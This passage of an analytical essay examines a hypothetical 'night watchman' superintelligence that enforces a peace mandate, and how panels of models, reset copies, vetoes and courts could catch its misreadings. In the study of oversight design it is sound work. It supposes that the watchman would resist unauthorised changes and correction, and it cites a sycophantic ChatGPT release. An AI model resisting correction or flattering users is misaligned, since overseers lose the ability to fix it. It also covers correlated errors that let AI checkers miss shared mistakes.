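Software companies can correct mistakes much faster. OpenAI released an overly flattering version of ChatGPT on 25 April and began withdrawing it on 28 April, according to its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces complaints about its programming tool to three changes. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic confirms Claude Code problems and promises stricter quality controls*, the company made the first change on 4 March and reversed it on 7 April. Internal tests had shown only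 slightly worse results on most tasks, but users soon said the tool seemed less intelligent.

Those users could compare the tool with what it had done for them the week before. A state that the night watchman audits might not know how the watchman treats other states, or what a correct reading would have required. Jackson's argument suggests that people notice a burden sooner if it falls on everyone. Hedden and Raghavan think faults may be easier to find and remove when every outcome comes from one algorithm. Both advantages depend on outsiders being able to see the outcomes.

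Hedden and Raghavan also identify a way a single system learns less than many. They simulated 1,000 people choosing in turn between two options, each person picking the one with the better record so far. If the better option has bad luck early, everyone may abandon it and never discover the mistake. This happened more often when everyone shared one record than when separate groups kept their own. Similarly, an enforcer that always reads "aggression" broadly never learns what would have happened under a narrow reading.

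Once somebody has settled a question, though, a single system can apply the answer to its next case. Dispersed courts may take much longer. *How Courts Do and Don't Respond to Statutory Overrides* reports that lower courts adapt quickly when the Supreme Court overrules itself, but often still cite a precedent as binding a decade after Congress has overridden it. The model has all twelve interpreters adopt a settled answer at once, so it may overstate how well they perform.

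### When widespread mistakes are worse

So far, we have assumed that twelve mistakes are twelve times as bad as one. Now suppose that harm equals the square of the share of cases decided wrongly. The harm is then 1 if every case is wrong and 0.25 if half are.

For *n* independent interpreters, each with a chance *p* of an overbroad reading, expected harm per year is

*p*² + *p*(1 − *p*)/*n*.

| Interpreters | Expected yearly harm when *p* is 20% |
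|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 0.12 |
| 12 | 0.053 |
| Unlimited | 0.04 |

One interpreter now causes nearly four times as much expected harm as twelve, although it makes the same number of mistakes on average. At the same rate of correction as before, the break-even detection time falls from 7.7 years to about two. To match the twelve without faster correction, a single interpreter would need a 5.3 per cent chance of error instead of 20 per cent. Copying removes most of the difference, because a 90 per cent chance of copying raises the twelve interpreters' expected harm to 0.185.

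Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) proved in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* that a hiring algorithm can be more accurate than any employer's own method and still lead to worse hires overall if all the employers use it, because several independent assessments contain more information than one. Hedden and Raghavan reply that the loss is usually modest when employers can choose their own methods, and that a shared algorithm does not increase unemployment if the number of jobs is fixed. Neither reply helps much here, because states could not choose a different night watchman and nothing limits how many incidents it could call aggression.

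Irreversible enforcement can resemble the squared case. If the night watchman wrongly destroys one country's weapons, that country's allies can protect it while it rearms, but if it wrongly destroys every country's weapons, no ally has any left to help with. Sah similarly argues that one bad dictator can do lasting damage to an economy, which may take many years to recover once its resources fall below some threshold.

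Harm grows faster than the number of mistakes when recovery depends on whatever the mistakes have spared. Permanence alone does not have this effect. If an enforcer wrongly demolishes a thousand sheds, the losses simply add up. But permanence does make later correction less useful. If the enforcer destroys all the weapons in its first month, it hardly matters whether somebody finds the error after two years or eight.

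For some irreversible harms, however, one interpreter is safer than many. Suppose that a single wrongful attack on a country's nuclear forces would start a world war. One interpreter adopting the overbroad reading could then be enough to start it, and the chance that at least one does so is 93 per cent with twelve interpreters but 20 per cent with one.

### What the model leaves out

The model does not measure unfairness between like cases. Two identical cases would get different results about 29 per cent of the time with twelve interpreters, but never with one. Someone who objects to unequal treatment in itself should count this against using many interpreters, even when the total number of mistakes is the same.

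It also gives each interpreter a fixed share of the cases. If an enforcement agency could take every case to the interpreter with the broadest reading, it would find an overbroad reading 93 per cent of the time, and the twelve interpreters would produce about 93,000 wrong decisions a year instead of 20,000. The ratchet could have the same effect if officials copied the broadest reading. Hedden and Raghavan observe that in job markets, too, having many decision-makers favours people with the resources to make more applications.

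Settlements may be wrong, a serious possibility because Shauku found little evidence that courts learn from conflict. If one in five settlements imposed the overbroad reading on everybody, the twelve would make about 197,000 wrong decisions over ten years, almost as many as they would make without any settlements.

Finally, the model lets people fix a mistake once they find it. Neyman's night watchman would resist unauthorised changes, so the powers might recognise an overbroad reading in the first year and still be unable to correct it. A stubborn official can also resist correction, but decides only a twelfth of the cases.

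### Which quantities matter most?

The comparison depends mainly on how often the machine misreads a term compared with an official, how much officials copy one another, how long mistakes last under each arrangement, and how quickly harm grows as mistakes spread. Over a ten-year period, changing one or two of these at a time gives very different break-even points.

| Assumption | The single interpreter does less harm if its mistakes last less than |
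|---|---|
| Original model | 7.7 years |
| Settlements take six years | 8.7 years |
| One settlement in five is wrong | 9.8 years |
| 90% chance that the twelve copy one reading | 9.8 years |
| The single interpreter has a 40% chance of error | 3.8 years |
| Harm grows with the square of the share | 2.0 years |
| Squared harm and 90% chance of copying | 9.2 years |

A low enough error rate can make up for slow correction. If every mistake does equal harm, an AI interpreter with less than about a 15 per cent chance of error would do less damage over ten years than the twelve officials, even if nobody ever corrected it.

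Sah considers whether a centralised system could achieve this by choosing its few decision-makers more carefully, as imperial China did with its civil service examinations. But candidates learn to pass the examination, and nobody can fully foresee which abilities will be needed later. Developers who test an AI system on old cases face the same two problems. For a word like "aggression", they also have to agree on the correct answers before they can count the system's errors.

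## Can disagreement be built into a single AI enforcer?

Anyone can count how often several AI systems disagree about a word like "aggression", even when there are no agreed answers to check them against. Designers could therefore try to keep one binding answer for every case and use the disagreements as a warning, like the one conflicting court rulings give. The warning helps only if it reaches somebody who can change the interpretation.

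### Panels of different models

In the simplest design, several separately trained models judge each case without seeing one another's answers. If they agree, their reading applies everywhere. If they disagree, people decide the case, and their answer applies everywhere.

Some splits between models are only chance. In *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction* (2026), different models that applied the same written principle to a pair of replies agreed about 72 per cent of the time on which reply it favoured. A single model agreed with itself about 80 per cent of the time when run again, so it disagreed with itself about 70 per cent as often as it disagreed with others. A panel should therefore run each model several times and count a split only when the models' usual answers differ.

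Disagreement between models can also point to badly written rules. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) wrote hundreds of thousands of requests that set one value against another, and checked the answers of five OpenAI models against OpenAI's published specification for their behaviour. All five models fell short of the specification on 1.1 per cent of randomly chosen requests and on 5.1 per cent of requests where they disagreed sharply. Many of the failures in the second group exposed contradictions or ambiguities in the specification. Three models, including one of the five being tested, judged compliance by majority vote. Any two of these judges agreed only about 70 per cent of the time, often because they interpreted the specification differently.

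Vernie and Grabmair (2026), in *By Their Fruits You Will Know Them*, located disagreement more precisely. They had nine models turn ten provisions of European Union law into logical decision trees, then searched by computer for facts on which two trees gave opposite answers. One provision bans certain systems that infer people's race from biometric data. Four models produced trees in which an exception covered any use by the police, while four others also required the police to have acquired the data lawfully. People disagree about the same exception. The European Commission's guidelines treat police work as one example within a single exception, while the campaign group AlgorithmWatch argues that the wording supports a narrower reading. The results showed which clause was in doubt and gave lawyers a specific case to argue about.

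The people who review the disputed cases could receive far too many. In *Not Self-Decidable* (2026), four models judged which legal requirements a computer could check mechanically, and they disagreed on 65 per cent of those from the EU's AI Act. Detailed guidance would reduce disagreement, but it might only hide the doubt. In *When Models Disagree*, Najera, Moon and colleagues (2026) asked four models to classify 1,260 public comments on a US rule about what shops must stock if they accept food benefits. All four models agreed on 1.4 per cent of comments when they could choose any label, and on 29.9 per cent when they had to use a list of 17 categories written by experts. Najera and colleagues argue that the list suppressed disagreement without resolving it, because a comment that made several arguments still had to go under one heading.

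The reviewers would also have to make choices that the text leaves open. *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (2026) examined cases where three leading models disagreed despite following the same detailed policy. In most of the sampled cases, each model cited a different provision of that policy. A human could decide only by bringing in a prior view of how suspicious to be of the user. Reviewers of the night watchman's cases would need a view of how suspicious to be of Russia or the United States, and the founders are unlikely to agree on one.

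### Mistakes that different models share

When all the members of a panel make the same mistake, there is no disagreement to reveal it. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, studied more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, compared with the 33 per cent expected if they had picked wrong answers at random. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when different companies had built them.

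Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, converted such overlap into a number of independent votes. If *k* judges' errors have an average correlation of *r*, the panel is worth about

*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

independent judges. Kohli asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, and compared their answers with the majority of 100 people. The correlation was 0.39, so the nine were worth about 2.2 independent judges. However many similar models joined, the panel could never be worth more than about 2.6. Asking the models to reason step by step made them slightly less independent. Kohli estimates that panels of people are worth about twice as many independent votes, though that estimate treats the people as interchangeable.

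Disagreement within a panel can still help reviewers find mistakes. Kohli's nine models were unanimous on 319 of 1,000 items and wrong on 9 per cent of those. On the items where they split, the most common answer was wrong 37 per cent of the time. About nine-tenths of the panel's mistakes were therefore on split items, but a reviewer would have had to read all 681 of those items to catch them. The remaining mistakes, about 29, would have gone unflagged because every model agreed.

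A panel can give more warnings if it includes models that make different mistakes, rather than only the most accurate ones. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* tested GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5. Each was right more than 90 per cent of the time on one set of comparisons, but all three erred together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have. Adding five weaker models to a panel of six leading ones doubled the number of independent votes, because the weaker models made different mistakes. *SynthAVE* (2026), which used models to check product descriptions, found that 21 judges were worth about 2.6 independent ones, although the panel still outperformed each of its members.

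| Panel | Judges | Approximate worth in independent votes |
|---|---|---|
| Kohli: models from seven families | 9 | 2.2 |
| *SynthAVE*: combinations of models and prompts | 21 | 2.6 |
| *Agreement Overstates Evidence*: GPT, Claude and Grok | 3 | 1.4 |
| The same study: leading models only | 6 | 1.9 |
| The same study: leading and weaker models | 11 | 3.8 |

The tasks differ, so these figures are best compared within a study. The three leading models had the most accurate majority vote on those comparisons, slightly ahead of the mixed panel of eleven. The founders might therefore let the strongest models decide and use weaker ones only to raise doubts. They would not need many, since *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026) found that adding a second judge reduced bias more than any later addition.

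### Reset copies and majority votes

Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, considers how an institution run by AI systems could pursue the same goals for millions of years. The systems' values could shift as they learn. When a new or important question comes up, the institution could start a fresh copy of the original system, whose values have had no time to shift, and tell it only what it needs to know.

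The briefing could sway the copy's answer. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman suggest starting several copies, giving each the evidence in a different order, and letting some of them advise on how to brief the others. If the answer depends on the order, or if a fresh copy rejects what an experienced one endorses, something may have gone wrong. These comparisons could catch an enforcer that had begun to treat fishing disputes as aggression because invasions had become rare.

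But this warning goes to the institution. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman say it could respond by choosing a safe but imperfect option, or even by keeping its systems away from the argument that caused the trouble. That makes sense for an institution that aims for stability, but it doesn't help a state that thinks the original reading was wrong unless someone outside the institution also hears about the disagreement.

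The essay also suggests a majority vote among many systems with slightly different backgrounds, to remove drift that is effectively random. Suppose each of eleven systems has a 10 per cent chance of having drifted into a broad reading, independently of the others. A majority will have drifted only about once in 3,400 times. But if the original system had a 10 per cent chance of reading the term too broadly from the start, every copy inherits its reading, and the majority is wrong 10 per cent of the time, however many copies vote. Resetting the copies would only restore the original mistake. Different models can also lean the same way, and a vote among them would preserve that lean. The five models that He and colleagues tested leaned towards broad readings.

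Voting can also hide dissent that should serve as a warning. Suppose nine copies classify an incident as aggression and two, whose briefings included a fuller history of the border, do not. The majority result ignores the two dissents, though those copies may be the only ones with the relevant facts. Publishing the count and the minority's reasons would let others judge whether the dissent was justified.

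The copies should also vote before they talk. Shu (2026), in *Unanimity Without Persuasion*, had seven models judge whether computer programs were correct, then showed each model the others' verdicts and reasons. After one round, unanimous verdicts rose from 39.5 to 95.2 per cent, while accuracy changed by less than a percentage point. At least one model had initially dissented on two-thirds of the panel's errors, but by the third round every wrong verdict was unanimous. Most of this happened even when Shu asked the models to reconsider without showing them any other verdict. These figures cover only the 291 of 600 programs on which every model gave a readable answer in every round, and those programs were easier than average.

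Discussion occasionally corrects an error that a whole group shares. In *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?* (2025), the stronger models abandoned a mistaken consensus about a third of the time. A sensible procedure would be to record each copy's vote separately, send split votes to people, and only then let the copies confer.

### The night watchman's own options

In *A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future*, Neyman lists several ways to settle what the mandate means. One is a court made up of people, AI systems, or people with AI assistants. A state could take a complaint there if it were allowed to bring a case itself rather than wait for the night watchman to refer one. Neyman leaves open who would appoint the judges. If the major powers appointed them, smaller states might doubt the court's independence.

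AI assistants could make the judges less independent of the system they are checking. In the study of public comments, a human reader labelled 40 of them alone, then saw the models' labels and revised 21. In twelve of these revisions, the reader adopted a view that a model had already given, and in the other nine, the reader introduced a view that no model had given at first. The exchange may have improved the labels, but Najera and colleagues did not measure whether it did. A judge who wrote down a provisional view before consulting the assistant could get the same help and still have a record of an independent opinion.

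Neyman also suggests telling the night watchman to simulate a panel of named people and find out what they would agree on. No real person would receive a warning, and the watchman would discard dissent by design because it would look only for agreement. Current models also overstate how much groups agree. Shao (2026), in *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task*, recreated 100 real group discussions of a logic puzzle, giving each AI participant a real person's starting answer. Among the 45 groups where every person had spoken, 51 per cent of the human groups ended in full agreement, compared with 85 per cent of the simulated groups in one mode and 96 per cent in another. When Shao replaced the puzzle's familiar letters and numbers with ordinary words, 74 per cent of the simulated groups in the second mode agreed on a wrong answer. A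 superintelligence might simulate people much better, but nobody could confirm that without sometimes asking the real panel.

A third option is to split the work among three systems: one decides what would keep the peace, another checks that the action falls within the mandate, and a third carries it out. Trainers could judge the checker only on questions of scope, so it would not share the first system's incentive to avoid missing an invasion. But the two might interpret the mandate's words the same way. Suppose each of them has a 20 per cent chance of reading a term too broadly. Both would be wrong 4 per cent of the time if their errors were independent, but about 13 per cent of the time if their errors had a correlation of 0.56, the figure for GPT, Claude and Grok. At that correlation, the check prevents only about a third of the overbroad readings. The checker's refusal can also warn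 outsiders, but only if the system has to report it.

Two national night watchmen would have stronger reasons to object to each other. But in Neyman's version, the American and Chinese systems oversee different countries, so only one of them would normally read each case. Their disagreements might show only when one system tried to stop the other by force. The two governments could instead have both systems read every case and require both to agree before either used force. That would expose disagreements earlier and restrain broad readings of the mandate, but each system could also protect its own side's aggression by refusing to agree.

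### Slowing down a new reading

Institutions can also delay a broad reading until people have had time to object. The enforcer could publish each new reading, with examples, before using it. AlgorithmWatch could criticise specific points in the Commission's guidelines on the AI Act because they were published, whereas the surveillance court's reading of "relevant" went without public criticism for seven years because it was secret. Publication is riskier in security matters. If the night watchman announced how many troops a state may gather at a border, an aggressor could gather just under that number.

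The enforcer could also try a new reading in one region first, much as an American appeals court's ruling binds only its own circuit. The old reading would still apply elsewhere, so people could compare the two. The founders would have to choose the region by lot, because otherwise the great powers might choose one other than their own. Even then, a trial might reveal little about rare events. If the region has five relevant incidents a year and the new reading gets one in five wrong, a year has a 33 per cent chance of passing without a mistake. It would be easier and safer to apply the new reading to old incidents on paper first and publish every verdict that changes.

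Another safeguard is to keep the narrower reading until people approve the broader one. American courts apply a similar principle, the rule of lenity, which resolves serious remaining doubt about a criminal statute in the defendant's favour. A panel can do something similar by letting a minority block action. *Beyond Consensus* (2025) tested this on models that tended to approve work they should have rejected. Letting four of them veto an approval worked better than majority voting, although the models' shared biases still limited the gain.

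The founders would need to define the "narrower" reading as the one that gives the enforcer less power, not the one that gives a word a narrower meaning. The night watchman must observe the world with as little intrusion as possible, so a narrow reading of "intrusion" would permit more surveillance. The founders would also have to prevent approval from becoming routine, as it seems to have become when the surveillance court kept renewing the phone programme.

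Finally, an outside body could hear appeals and reverse a reading. The United Nations has a partial version of this. The Security Council keeps a list of people it links to al-Qaeda, and every member state must freeze their assets. In 2008 the European Union's highest court annulled the EU's freeze on the assets of one of them, the Saudi businessman Yassin Kadi, because he had not had a proper chance to see the evidence against him and respond. The following year, the Council created an independent ombudsperson to examine requests for removal. Since 2011, when the ombudsperson recommends removing a name, it comes off the list unless the responsible committee unanimously decides to keep it or one of its members refers the question to the full Council.

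Apart from that last exception, the rule puts the burden on those who want to keep a contested decision. Neyman's amendment procedure puts it on those who want a change, because a single major power could block one. The founders could keep that procedure for rewriting the mandate but make it easier to reverse an interpretation of it.

### A military exercise near a frontier

Neyman's clear case is Russia preparing to invade Poland. Suppose instead that Russia moves 60,000 troops to the Polish border, calls it an exercise and announces no end date. Field hospitals arrive, but the night watchman finds no order to attack. Until now, it has intervened only when it had evidence of such an order. Under its new reading, any force able to invade at short notice would count as preparation for aggression, so it could disable the tanks.

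Seven models vote separately. Five accept the new reading, and two reject it because earlier exercises of this size ended peacefully. The founders' rules require at least six votes for force, so the night watchman does not destroy the tanks. It may still take steps that it can undo, so it warns Russia, watches the border more closely and publishes the vote with both sets of reasons.

The case now goes to a human court, which has three days to decide. To find out what the models disagree about, the court first asks them to vote again, assuming Russia has no plan to attack. If all seven answer "not aggression", they disagreed about Russia's intentions, and better intelligence could settle the matter. If the vote is still five to two, they disagree about whether "aggression" includes merely being able to invade, which is a question about the mandate.

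Suppose it is the second. Poland argues that an open-ended threat is itself coercion. Russia argues that every large army can invade somebody, so the new reading would let the night watchman disarm anyone. The court keeps the old reading, but rules that a state must announce an end date and admit observers if it wants the night watchman to treat its troops as being on exercise. The ruling is added to the fixed examples that the system compares later cases with, so it also applies to American exercises near China.

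Caution could be disastrous in a case like that of February 2022, when troops that Russia had sent to Belarus for a joint exercise took part in the invasion of Ukraine. The three-day wait is tolerable only because the night watchman could still stop an attack after it began. If it could not, the founders would have to let it use force on weaker evidence and accept more false alarms.

The panel could also be unanimously wrong. If all seven models had accepted the new reading, the case would not have gone to the court, and the night watchman would have disabled the tanks. Russia therefore needs a right to appeal even when the models are unanimous. An appeal after the tanks were disabled could not restore them, but it could stop the night watchman from applying the same reading to the next exercise.

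### Is it still a single interpreter?

A critic might object that if the court can overrule the night watchman, the night watchman is no longer the single interpreter, and the design has brought back the human officials it was supposed to replace. The critic is right that a court able to reverse every reading is the final interpreter, and its own mistakes may last a long time because nobody can overrule it.

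But the design keeps much of the advantage of a single interpreter. Between appeals, one reading governs every case, so a state's treatment does not depend on which official it gets. A judge who strays can affect only the disputes that reach the court, and only with the votes of colleagues. The Federal Circuit interpreted patent law for the whole country in much the same way, and the Supreme Court could reverse it. However, the Supreme Court left the Federal Circuit's test for attorney's fees in place for nine years, while no conflicting ruling drew the justices' attention to it. An appeal court for the night watchman would need the panel's published splits, or complaints from states, to identify which readings to review.

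A check that never threatens the system's authority would satisfy the critic, but it would have to consist of copies of the system, closely related systems or a simulated panel, which tend to miss the same mistakes. Before they switch the system on, the founders have to decide whether an outsider may overrule it. Neyman's night watchman would resist unauthorised changes, so a court they tried to add later might be unable to make it obey.
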